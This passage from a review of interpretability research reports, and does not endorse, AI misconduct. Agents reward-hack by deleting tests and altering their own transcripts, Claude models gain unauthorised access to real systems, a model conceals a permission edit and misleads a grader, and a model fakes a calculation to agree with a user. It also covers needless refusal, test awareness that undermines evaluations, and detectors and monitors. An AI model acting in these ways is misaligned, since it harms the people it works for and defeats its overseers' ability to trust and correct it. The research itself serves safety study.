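| Harmless but alarming requests refused | 17% | 100% | 59% |
| Harmful requests not refused | 86% | 1% | 8% |

This is good evidence for the explanation, because about 1% as many examples prevented far more needless refusals. But the model still refused most of the harmless requests that sounded alarming, and it refused fewer harmful ones. The repair also didn't require access to the model's activations.

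### Weakening and strengthening refusal

A developer who can't retrain a model might try to reduce its needless refusals by steering. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, examined why this tends to damage warranted refusals as well. They gave Llama-3.1-8B harmless tasks with alarming content, such as judging the sentiment of "How to kill a person?", and compared its needless refusals with its refusals of harmful requests.

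The direction for warranted refusals was much the same whatever the task. The direction for needless refusals differed between tasks, and its average had a cosine similarity of only 0.41 with the warranted one. Activations for a needlessly refused translation were close to those for translations the model completed, not to those for harmful requests. The researchers then compared removing the general refusal direction with an adjustment specific to each task:

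| | Before | General direction removed | Task-specific adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needless refusals | 55% | 25% | 0% |
| Warranted refusals | 65% | 20% | 30% |

Removing the general direction reduced needless refusals by 30 percentage points and warranted ones by 45, so it did more harm than good. The task-specific adjustment was more selective but still eliminated over half of the warranted refusals. The sample was small, with 48 needless refusals from only two kinds of task. A probe could separate the two kinds of refusal almost perfectly from the first layer, but Maskey and colleagues suspect it was detecting differences in wording.

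Strengthening refusal can make a model refuse harmless requests too. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* tested its 11 directions on 200 requests, half of them harmful, chosen so that each model initially refused half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones. With strong steering, Gemma 2 refused 92% to 100% of the harmful requests and 93% to 100% of the harmless ones, depending on the direction. Its accuracy in deciding what to refuse stayed between 49% and 51.5%, so steering made it refuse more without making it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Directions built from sparse autoencoder features had the same problem.

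*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that refusals due to ignorance share a main direction with safety refusals, and that what researchers learn from safety refusals carries over to refusals due to ignorance better than the reverse. A developer who weakens safety refusals to make a model more helpful might therefore also make it more likely to invent answers.

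### When fewer refusals do not help

Even if a developer removes only needless refusals, the answers that replace them may be bad. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) studied how models respond to posts in which people disclose suicidal thoughts. A model that refuses to engage can leave someone in distress without support. Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, failed to engage with 21% to 28% of these posts, depending on the dataset.

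The researchers computed a refusal direction from ordinary harmful and harmless requests, leaving out anything about suicide or self-harm. The direction still predicted which posts Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B would refuse, with AUROCs between 0.73 and 0.93. Removing it nearly eliminated explicit refusals, while removing a random direction had little effect. This is decent evidence that the models refuse people in distress partly through the same mechanism they use to refuse harmful requests.

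But the responses became worse. Another model checked them for problems such as ignoring the person's distress or giving inaccurate information. Removing the refusal direction increased the share of responses with at least one problem in five of six comparisons. On Reddit posts, the share rose from 45% to 71% in Phi-4-mini and from 48% to 72% in Llama. Both models also became less likely to acknowledge the risk of suicide.

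Prompting the models with instructions written with clinicians worked much better. It significantly reduced problems in 22 of 24 comparisons across eight models and three datasets, and it made the models that refused most often refuse less. Restoring the refusal signal in Phi-4-mini while keeping the instructions raised refusals on the Reddit posts from 1.7% to 10.5%, but only 3.7% of responses had a problem. The instructions must therefore have improved the responses mostly in some way other than suppressing refusal. A developer who correctly traced the refusals to this signal and removed it would have made the model less safe for these users.

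### Calculations that did not happen

A user may not notice when a model claims to have done work that it hasn't, whereas a refusal is easy to see. Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to compare what Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote about three calculations with how it arrived at its answers.

When Haiku needed the square root of 0.64, the graph contained a real calculation based on the square root of 64. When it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't compute directly, it claimed to have used a calculator, though it didn't have one. The graph contained no sign of a calculation, so Haiku was apparently guessing, but the researchers couldn't rule out a calculation that their method had missed.

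In the third case, Haiku had to find the same cosine and then multiply it by 5, and the user claimed to have worked out by hand that the answer was 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8. According to the graph, it got this number by working backwards from the hint:

$$4 \div 5 = 0.8$$

The cosine is actually about 0.755 (in radians). Haiku's written steps looked like an independent calculation that confirmed the user's answer, but the number had come from that answer.

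Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 and for dividing by 5 moved Haiku's response away from 0.8, as expected from the graph. The researchers also varied the hint. If Haiku was working backwards, a hint of 3 should lead it to a cosine of 0.6. Its reasoning consistently ended at whatever answer the user suggested, whereas in the square-root problem it reached the correct answer whatever the hint. This second test is persuasive, but anyone who suspects that a model is copying a hint can run it without interpretability tools.

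This experiment didn't test whether tracing could reveal faked reasoning that nobody suspected, which would be a more valuable use. Lindsey and colleagues chose artificial problems and had a clear guess about what they would find. They also couldn't explain why Haiku used the hint, because the graphs leave out what causes the model's attention patterns.

### Detecting work that games the grader

Developers often train agents (models that carry out a series of actions, such as editing and running code) by rewarding them when an automatic check passes. Reward hacking means satisfying the check without doing the task, for example by deleting a test that the program fails. In September 2026, Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* reported it in 50% to 96% of attempts by three leading open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three agent benchmarks. The paper's broad definition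 includes reasoning about hidden tests and copying a remembered solution after being told to solve the problem independently, so these rates don't mean that the models sabotaged most of their tests.

Goodfire's researchers compared average activations on simple, artificial code examples and found a direction that accompanies reward hacking. They then looked for the ordinary web text that activated it most strongly, to see what it represented. One passage described manufacturers designing computer chips to do well on speed tests rather than in normal use. Another described a program that cheated at converting aerial photographs into maps by hiding information in the image. These passages share no code with the original examples, so the direction probably represents something like gaming a measure. They don't show that the direction causes the cheating, and the word "know" in the paper's title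 overstates this evidence.

Goodfire also reported that probes caught reward hacking that language models missed when they read the agents' written reasoning. Reading the reasoning is less reliable if agents can change the record. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for ways to cheat on an evaluation. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts that the evaluation organisation METR found the agents had researched how to alter their own transcripts and had made small changes to about 7% of those it evaluated. However, OpenAI said that its usual monitor of written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Because that monitor wasn't running, the incident supports using text monitors more than it supports replacing them.

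*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail on how well such detectors can work. The researchers collected 173,561 attempts by Qwen3-8B at programming problems. They usually had to encourage cheating in the prompt, because the model cheated in only 0.9% of attempts with a neutral prompt. They also labelled failed attempts as cheating if the model had tried to cheat. Otherwise, an agent that deleted one failing test and then failed another would have counted as honest. Labelling attempts this way substantially improved detection.

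Their best detector combined probes on the residual stream with simple features of the finished code. It had an average AUROC of 0.997 for distinguishing cheating from honest attempts at the same problem. The detectors also worked on attempts whose prompts didn't permit cheating. Jiang and colleagues then used a detector to penalise cheating during further training. Without the penalty, 82% to 91% of the solutions that passed the visible tests came from cheating. With a strong penalty, the share was 1% to 5%. The model still produced honest, correct solutions, and the detector remained accurate.

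These results are excellent, but they cover only one small model on tasks of at most three turns. Some of the cheating was also easy to spot without a probe. Where Qwen could edit the tests, 98.2% of its cheating attempts changed them, so comparing the test files before and after would have caught nearly all of these attempts, though it would also have flagged any honest changes. The LessWrong post *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* describes a more extreme case, in which a very small model was trained on arithmetic with a planted bug in the checker. Probes detected the cheating almost perfectly, but so did simple checks of the output. Probes have a clearer advantage when the cheating leaves no obvious trace in the finished work.

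The choice of training examples also affects what a detector learns. Jiang and colleagues say that, in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) labelled each text by whether a cheating model or a normal one had produced it. A detector trained this way could learn to recognise the model instead of the cheating.

As with hallucination detectors, the share of warnings that are false depends on how common the failure is. So a detector whose warnings are mostly correct for the models Goodfire tested could give mostly false alarms for Qwen3-8B under a neutral prompt.

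### Buttons that are not on the page

Agents also fail without cheating. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (November 2026), Aghzal, Geva and colleagues investigated why web agents try to use parts of a page that don't exist. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct carry out tasks on live websites and gave it a list of the available actions at each step. Of its 2,071 actions, 32.6% weren't on the list. For example, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the car-sales site CarMax, Qwen tried to type into a search box that wasn't there, although it could have clicked "Shop".

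Many of the invented elements had names like "Search", "Explore" or "Find". Qwen seemed to be using a strategy that was reasonable for websites in general but didn't fit this one. A probe on the last token of the prompt predicted these errors with an AUROC of 0.80, before Qwen had written anything.

The researchers also steered with a probe trained at the point where Qwen begins to specify the page element. This corrected 85% of the invented actions but turned 7% of the valid ones into invented ones. If these rates held for 1,000 actions, the number of invented ones would fall from 326 to about 96, although an action that exists may still be the wrong one for the task. But when the researchers presented the same actions as a numbered list instead of in JSON, a common data format, both the probe and the steering became much less effective. The probe's direction evidently depended on the format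 of the list as well as on the error.

Aghzal and colleagues had less success explaining the errors. Adding noise to the action list lowered the probability that Qwen would write "Search" to 0.33, while adding it to the task description left it at 0.67. So the list matters, but they couldn't tell which of its properties leads Qwen to invent an element. The relevant part of the prompt also varied, because in about half of the valid steps Qwen had used the same element before and could recover its name from its action history.

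No small group of components explained the errors either. The best combination of changes to attention heads and MLPs corrected only 8.9% of them. Greatly amplifying one MLP did make Qwen produce invalid actions, but these were strings of nonsense, not plausible search boxes. Causing a failure of the same general type doesn't mean a researcher has found the cause of the original one. Sparse autoencoder features didn't help, because those that differed most between valid and invented actions mostly promoted unrelated words.

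### Mistakes that develop over many steps

The same team, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, gives a more general reason for these difficulties in a position paper, *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*. They distinguish errors in a single output from errors in a whole trajectory, the sequence of an agent's actions and their results. Leaving a bracket out of a command is an error in a single output, and existing tools have explained some errors like this. An agent makes a trajectory error if it goes to Wikipedia when it must find a footballer's statistics on ESPN. The mistake is in its plan, even though each click may be sensible given the one before.

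Activation patching needs two closely matched runs, but agent runs soon differ in almost everything because each action changes the page the agent reads next. In the web study, the researchers tried to create matched pairs by removing Qwen's chosen action from the list. Qwen invented an action in only 38% of these cases, and the two runs were no longer comparable after one step.

Researchers may also examine the wrong step. If an agent makes a bad decision at step 3 and fails at step 10, even a perfect explanation of step 10 might show only that the agent responded reasonably to a situation it could no longer recover from. Part of the cause can also be outside the model. If a website changes overnight, the same internal computation can succeed one day and fail the next.

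The web study is imperfect evidence for this argument. The researchers suggest that the early probe signal may reflect a commitment built up over previous steps. But Qwen could equally have made the mistake while processing the current page's action list, which it has already done by the last token of the prompt. An invented button is also visible in a single output, unlike a bad plan.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team described the same gap in December 2025, writing that most existing techniques struggle with "large models, complex environments, agentic behaviour and long chains of thought" (quoted by Henry). Probes work better on long runs than attribution graphs do, because a probe can score every token automatically. Aghzal and colleagues want benchmarks in which researchers know in advance what triggered each failure, so that they can test whether new methods explain trajectories.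 They didn't have this information in the web study, so they couldn't have confirmed that an explanation was correct.

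## Investigating harmful behaviour in trained models

A tendency is harder to find than a single mistake, such as an invented button, because it may appear only in situations nobody thought to test. For example, a model may flatter users or hide that it broke a rule only in those situations. Researchers therefore look for internal activity that recurs across many answers, and for the training that produced it. They often practise on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to misbehave. Because they know which behaviour they trained into the model, they can check whether a tool finds it. Aghzal and colleagues could not do this with their web agent.

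### Directions for character traits

A persona vector is a direction in activation space that represents a character trait. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced the method in *Persona Vectors*, a 2025 study from Anthropic. They concentrated on malice, hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They find a vector in three steps:

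1. Given a short description of the trait, a language model writes pairs of opposite instructions, such as "be malicious" and "be kind", and questions likely to reveal the trait.
2. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of instruction. Another model scores the answers, and the researchers discard those that didn't follow the instructions.
3. The researchers average the residual stream over the remaining answers in each group and subtract one average from the other.

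To monitor a conversation, they measure how far an activation $h$ points along the persona vector $v$:

$$s = \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

If the average activations for malicious and kind answers are (3, 1) and (1, 2), the vector is (2, −1). Projecting an activation of (4, 1) onto this vector gives a malice score of 3.1, and projecting (1, 3) gives −0.4. Scores at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, correlated with how strongly the answer showed the trait, with coefficients of 0.75 to 0.83. Most of this correlation came from differences between kinds of instruction, so the scores are less useful for predicting which of two similar conversations will show the trait.

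The researchers also trained models on bad examples and tested two ways to limit the damage. Subtracting the vector after training made the trait rarer, but strong steering lowered the models' scores on MMLU. Adding the vector during training worked better, because the vector already pushes the model towards the trait and training therefore changes the weights less in that direction. The researchers stopped adding the vector once training ended.

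The third use is to screen training data by comparing the score of each answer in the data with the score of the answer the model would have written itself. If the answers in a dataset average 3.1 for malice and the model's own average 1.1, the difference of 2.0 predicts that training on the data will make the model more malicious. The method also found harmful examples that a language-model filter had missed. In real chat data, training on requests for romantic role-play tended to increase sycophancy, and training on answers to vague questions tended to increase hallucination.

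The hallucination vector may not explain why Haiku invented a paper by Karpathy. The vector comes from answers in which the model was following an instruction to make things up, and Haiku had no such instruction. Instructed and uninstructed fabrication may share a direction, but steering with the vector can't establish that they do.

### Broad misconduct from narrow training

Chen, Arditi and colleagues found that training a model on flawed maths could make it more malicious. This is an example of emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad answer leads to harmful behaviour on unrelated subjects. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI investigated its cause in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). After they trained GPT-4o on insecure code or on wrong advice in a single area, such as health, it gave malicious answers to ordinary questions.

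They used a sparse autoencoder to compare the model's activations before and after the bad training, selected the features whose activity had risen most, and steered the model with each one. A few features had large effects. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Amplifying it in the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and suppressing it in the badly trained models made such answers less common. In some experiments, the feature's activity rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the usual tests still detected no misconduct.

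These results suggest that the bad training strengthened a persona the model had already learned in pretraining, rather than teaching it many separate kinds of misconduct. If so, a small amount of training on good examples should undo the damage. In the model trained on insecure code, training on 120 examples of secure code reduced measured misconduct to zero. This fits the explanation well, but a developer could have tried the same repair without an autoencoder. The autoencoder provided the explanation and the early warning.

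### Training a model to describe activations

Persona vectors require someone to name the trait, and OpenAI's comparison requires a version of the model from before the harmful training. An auditor may have only a strange transcript, with no trait to name and no earlier model. For such cases, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains copies of Claude to translate activations into ordinary English.

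A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, both adapted from copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives one residual stream vector in place of a word in its prompt, and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor reads only those paragraphs and tries to reproduce the vector. Training rewards the verbaliser for text that leads to an accurate reconstruction, and improves the reconstructor at the same time. The researchers measure success by

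$$\text{variance explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

where $h$ is the original vector, $\hat{h}$ the reconstruction and $\bar{h}$ the average of all the vectors. Guessing the average every time scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The trained NLAs scored 0.6 to 0.8.

The text can score well on this measure without making sense, because the two parts could develop a private code. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both parts on readable summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, then penalised the verbaliser for drifting from that style. They also checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the finished text, shuffling its points or translating it into French. These changes made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so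 most of the information must be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The summaries may have biased the verbaliser, however. The researchers had asked Opus 4.5 to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each passage, so the verbaliser may have learned some of Opus's guesses about how models think. The researchers did not study this possibility carefully.

### Auditing Claude Opus 4.6

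Anthropic used NLAs when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one conversation, Opus switched to Russian after the user mentioned vodka. The NLA text referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and Opus still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne, so the mention of vodka doesn't seem to explain the switch. In all five conversations they studied, each with a different language, the NLA text repeatedly mentioned the language Opus would switch to long before Opus used it, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

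The model seemed to give too much weight to the user's supposed native language, so the researchers suspected that some training examples had questions translated into English but answers left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. Because the evidence in the data was independent of the interpretability tool, this is one of the best diagnoses of a fault in a commercial model. The remaining test would be to train the model without those examples and see whether it stops switching languages.

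In another case, the researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for a problem whose answer is 491, and Opus reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA text suggested that Opus had worked out 491 before using the tool. An attribution graph supported this. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while Opus was still processing the question, and it later outweighed a feature for 92 from the tool's result. The NLA text also mentioned deception, but only at the token where Opus gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that Opus had registered the mismatch and had not planned to deceive anyone.

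The audit also looked for signs that Opus recognised when it was being tested. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, the results don't show how it behaves otherwise. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic had already met this problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet's rate of misconduct in the company's existing tests fell to 0%, but the rate rose to about 8% when researchers subtracted a direction for awareness of being tested.

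The researchers took NLA readings at 50 random tokens of each Opus 4.6 response and counted the response as test-aware if any reading referred to a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the work, reports that 16% of responses in a test of destructive coding were test-aware, even though Opus never wrote that it suspected a test. The figure was 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and less than 1% for ordinary conversations with users.

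These percentages depend on the number of readings per response. If each reading had a 0.5% chance of a false alarm, taking 50 readings per response would flag about 22% of responses by accident. The low figure for ordinary conversations shows that false alarms are much rarer than that there. The measure also changed as expected when the researchers steered Opus towards or away from test awareness, and it usually fell when they made the test prompts more realistic. But it missed some cases in a test where Opus had an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, because Opus wrote about its suspicions more often than the NLA detected them. Researchers can therefore use the measure to find which tests a model is more likely to recognise, but not to estimate how often it recognises them.

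### When the explanation is invented

NLAs hallucinate too. In one example, the verbaliser quoted the words "Wearing my white jacket" from a text that didn't contain them. For a text about Korean historical records, it named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. These false claims usually have the right theme but the wrong details. Claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, so the researchers give those more weight. Deleting a true claim also tends to damage the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but not reliably enough to test a single claim.

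An auditor can catch a false quotation by checking the text, but a false claim about the model's internal processing is much harder to catch. The verbaliser is itself a language model, so it might recover only that an engineer is planning to shut Claude down, and then add a suspicion that would be plausible in such a scene. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbaliser could describe things the activation doesn't contain, and that they can't trace which part of an activation led to which words.

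Researchers can test a claim in the NLA text by editing it. In one experiment, the user asked Opus for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA text, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered Opus with the difference at a single token of the prompt. Opus then gave odd numbers much more often, and a random vector of the same kind had less effect. Because the edit changed the text about the reward and not the answer, this is good evidence that the verbaliser had described something that influenced the choice. But Opus's behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model. In a similar experiment, editing a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" worked only about half the time.

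### Finding a planted motive

To measure whether NLAs help with a whole investigation, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a model organism based on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its training included invented documents about an Oxford study of reward models, the models that score answers during training. The documents listed 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught Haiku to act on 47 of them and to conceal why. An AI agent then had to interview the model, inspect its activations and work out that its odd behaviour was meant to exploit the biases of reward models.

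Agents without access to the training data found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts when they had an NLA, and in less than 3% when they did not, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders revealed features for single habits, such as adding chocolate, but not the motive that connected them. The invented documents were not in the training data for the NLA or the autoencoder, but the NLA started as a copy of the altered Haiku and so inherited some knowledge of them.

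This is a large improvement, but at least 85% of the audits still failed. If each audit had a 15% chance of success, ten independent audits would succeed at least once about 80% of the time, but someone would have to recognise the correct report among the wrong ones. The agents also had some help from earlier research, because the NLA read a layer where Lindsey and colleagues had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a later layer produced text about individual biases but not about the motive, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

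Researchers in Anthropic's Fellows programme have used neurons instead of dictionary features to find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. An auditor using neurons doesn't need a dictionary whose training data included the hidden behaviour. An auditor who has the original model can also compare the same neuron before and after fine-tuning, as in the earlier study of safety neurons.

*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) objects to this kind of evidence because models built to misbehave may be unusually easy to diagnose. The altered Haiku is an example. Its documents explicitly named and described the motive, and its training then reinforced dozens of habits with the same cause. Agents with access to the early training data often found the documents almost immediately by searching for "reward model", and an NLA didn't help them. A harmful tendency that developed by accident might have no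 name, no single source and no document that describes it. Success rates for real failures could therefore be lower than 12% to 15%. The language-switching case is valuable partly because nobody had planted that fault.

### Reading single words with the J-lens

The J-lens, which Shone and Dunlap used to read neurons, describes an activation with a list of single words instead of sentences. Anthropic introduced it in a 2026 study of a "global workspace" in language models. In cognitive science, a global workspace is a limited store whose contents many mental processes can use. The idea is useful for diagnosis because a model may hold a concept in a form it could put into words and use in later reasoning, even if the concept never appears in its answer.

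The J stands for Jacobian, a table of how much each number in a model's output would change if each number in an earlier vector changed slightly. The researchers average these tables over many token positions to get one matrix $\bar{J}$ for each layer. If $u_t$ is the stored vector for token $t$, the token's score is

$$z_t = u_t \cdot \bar{J} h$$

For the Dallas prompt, a good lens should give "Texas" a high score in the middle layers, even though the model writes only "Austin". Once researchers have the matrix, each reading takes little computation, whereas an NLA has to generate about 500 tokens per activation.

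Each entry in the original J-lens's table is an average across positions, so a few unusual positions can distort it. If an entry is 0.4 at one position, 0.6 at a second and −4 at a third, the average is −1, which has the wrong sign for the first two. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, reported an improved version that sorts activations into clusters, calculates a separate table for each, and learns which clusters to ignore. It revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original. They describe the result as preliminary, but it means a strange word from the original J-lens could come from the averaging rather than the model.

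### Incidents on real computer systems

By September 2026 Anthropic had disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company searched about 481 million transcripts for further cases. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million. Claude then reviewed those and found the same four incidents but no others as serious.

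This search relied on text, and NLAs couldn't have replaced it because a single 10,000-token transcript would require about 5 million tokens of NLA text. Internal evidence is more useful once investigators have found an incident and want to know why it happened. For example, the model may have represented the target as a real company and attacked it anyway, or it may have taken the simulation at face value. Its actions might look the same in both cases, but the two would need different fixes. Lindsey writes that such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted and on what in its context influenced the decision.

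In August, while Anthropic's analysis was still under way, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to poor operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The statement also covered a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model acted outside the test's scope in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

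Earlier cases involving Claude Mythos Preview show more specifically what internal evidence can add. In one, the model inserted code that gave it permission to edit a file it shouldn't have been able to change, then removed the code and described this as tidying up. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that features for "strategic manipulation" and "concealment" were active, and that a verbaliser described the step as a "cleanup to avoid detection". In another case, the model used a macro (a shortcut that expands into longer code) after being told not to, and added a variable stating that it had used none. The NLA text described the variable as a way to mislead the grader, an idea that appeared nowhere in the model's written reasoning.

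An investigator who read only the text could have accepted the explanation about tidying up. The internal evidence makes concealment more likely, particularly because two methods agreed. However, a concealment feature might be active whenever an action resembles concealment, just as a deception feature might be active when the model processes a spy novel. A stronger test would suppress the feature and check whether the model stopped removing its traces but still completed the task.

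Outsiders can't easily check such findings, because Anthropic controls access to Claude's activations. Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of at least eight weeks into the four earlier incidents. The agreement gives METR wide access to transcripts and allows employees to share confidential information. The UK institute published its own report on the Mythos 5 runs alongside Anthropic's.

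### Two laboratories change their aims

None of these investigations required a complete account of how a model works. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had reached a similar conclusion in December 2025, when it announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Nanda and colleagues were disappointed with the field's progress towards that goal, including their own. Sparse autoencoders still left large errors that showed no sign of disappearing, and when researchers switched off parts of a model, other parts still compensated.

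The team also thought it had measured progress badly. For much of 2024, it had tried to make autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer features, without knowing how much accuracy was needed for them to be useful. The team learned more from practical tests, such as the one in which ordinary probes beat autoencoders at detecting harmful intent. Like Peng and colleagues, it still considers autoencoders good for discovery.

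The team's new approach is to choose a safety problem, find a measurable proxy task, and try the simplest methods first. Its main example is Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested. The direction that worked best came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and autoencoder features did no better.

Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that a task can be a poor substitute for the real problem. A lie detector that responds only to explicit statements such as "I should lie now" could do perfectly in a test and still miss strategic deception. One reader of the post objected that the approach would discourage important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their work would be useful for. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that demanding results on tasks crowds out understanding, and that NLAs provide neither results nor understanding, because nobody can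 trace their explanations and the verbaliser can invent what it should detect. The criticism of NLAs is right that their explanations cannot be traced, but it understates how useful they can be. In the language-switching case, an untraceable explanation led to a specific, correct prediction about the training data.

Anthropic announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Its interpretability team had mainly aimed to break models down into understandable parts and describe how they interact. Lindsey writes that over the past year the team has moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misconduct that models don't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise.

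One reason is that recent incidents created a need for investigations and clear public explanations. Another is that developers may soon learn less from a model's written reasoning. Lindsey cites Anthropic's own finding about Mythos 5.2 and OpenAI's report that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

The original goal still has supporters elsewhere, including Cammarata. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Nanda and colleagues don't want research toward the original goal to stop, but they consider it one bet among several.

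## When a traced cause is wrong

Anthropic could confirm why Opus 4.6 switched languages because its researchers found the faulty examples in the training data. Most diagnoses can't be checked against an independent record like this. Researchers instead steer a feature, remove it or read its description, and each of these methods can produce convincing evidence for the wrong cause.

### Pushing a feature beyond its normal range

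When researchers strengthened Ferrando and colleagues' "unknown" feature, Gemma 2 2B declined far more questions about unfamiliar names. The published steering pushed the feature to about 118, but *Does the Model Use the Feature?* measured it on 400 questions about unfamiliar names and found no value above 32. The steering result therefore doesn't show that Gemma normally declines because this feature is active.

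The researchers then set the feature to chosen values at the last token of the name and counted how often Gemma declined:

| Value of the "unknown" feature | Questions declined, out of 400 |
|---|---|
| Unchanged (typically about 5) | 148 |
| 15.5, high but natural | 154 |
| 118, far above any natural value | 196 |

At the natural value, refusals rose by 1.5 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The published steering had raised them by 46 points, much more than the increase in even the last row, probably because it also changed the tokens after the name.

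An experiment may find no effect because it is too weak to detect one. The researchers therefore repeated their experiment with a direction for refusal, which they computed from prompts that told Gemma either to answer or to refuse. Setting this direction to a natural value raised refusals by 29 points, so the method can detect a real effect.

They also tested the "known" feature by asking the same question with a common name and a rare one, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" and "BFP4F" for the same video game. Gemma's accuracy was 11.2 percentage points higher with the common name. Copying the whole residual stream vector from the common name into the question with the rare one recovered 10.6 of those points, while copying only the "known" feature recovered none. The information that helped Gemma was therefore in some other part of the vector.

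These results weaken the case that the two features explain Gemma's behaviour, although the features still distinguish known from unknown names. The same doubt applies to the "known answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, because Lindsey and colleagues often needed very strong interventions to change the model's answers.

### Sufficient, necessary or neither

A feature is sufficient for a behaviour if adding it produces the behaviour, and necessary if removing it prevents the behaviour. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* tests both with pairs of questions, one about a familiar name and one about an unfamiliar name. Installation copies the feature's value from the unfamiliar name into the familiar question, and removal does the reverse. The researchers divide each effect by $\Delta$, the normal difference in refusals between the two kinds of question:

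$$\text{installation} = \frac{\text{rise in refusals}}{\Delta}, \qquad \text{removal} = \frac{\text{fall in refusals}}{\Delta}$$

Suppose a model refuses 60% of questions about unfamiliar names and 20% of questions about familiar ones, a difference of 40 points. If installation raises refusals on familiar names from 20% to 30%, it scores 10/40, or 0.25. If removal lowers refusals on unfamiliar names from 60% to 40%, it scores 20/40, or 0.5.

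In a third test, called rescue, the researchers disrupt the behaviour at an earlier layer, restore only the feature, and measure how much of the behaviour returns. These are the results:

| What the researchers changed | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unknown" feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 | not tested |
| "Known" feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 | not tested |
| Familiarity direction, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
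| Familiarity direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| 147 grammar features, Pythia 70M | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

The familiarity directions are differences between average activations for known and unknown names. The last row shows a well-supported cause of a much simpler behaviour, a tiny model's choice of "is" or "are" to match the subject. The researchers tested it on new nouns because the published test set used the same nouns as the training set. Random sets of the same number of features, active about as often, changed the model's preference by at most 0.65, compared with a natural difference of 7.32.

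None of the four results for the two single features in Gemma is clearly different from zero, but they come from only 148 pairs, so the features could still have a modest effect. The Llama result is odder because its familiarity direction is almost sufficient for a refusal but hardly necessary.

### When steering works and removal does nothing

A small example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose two features, $U$ and $W$, are both 0 for familiar names and 10 for unfamiliar ones. A model declines to answer when a score $d$ is above 5. In model A, $W$ does nearly all the work. In model B, either feature is enough:

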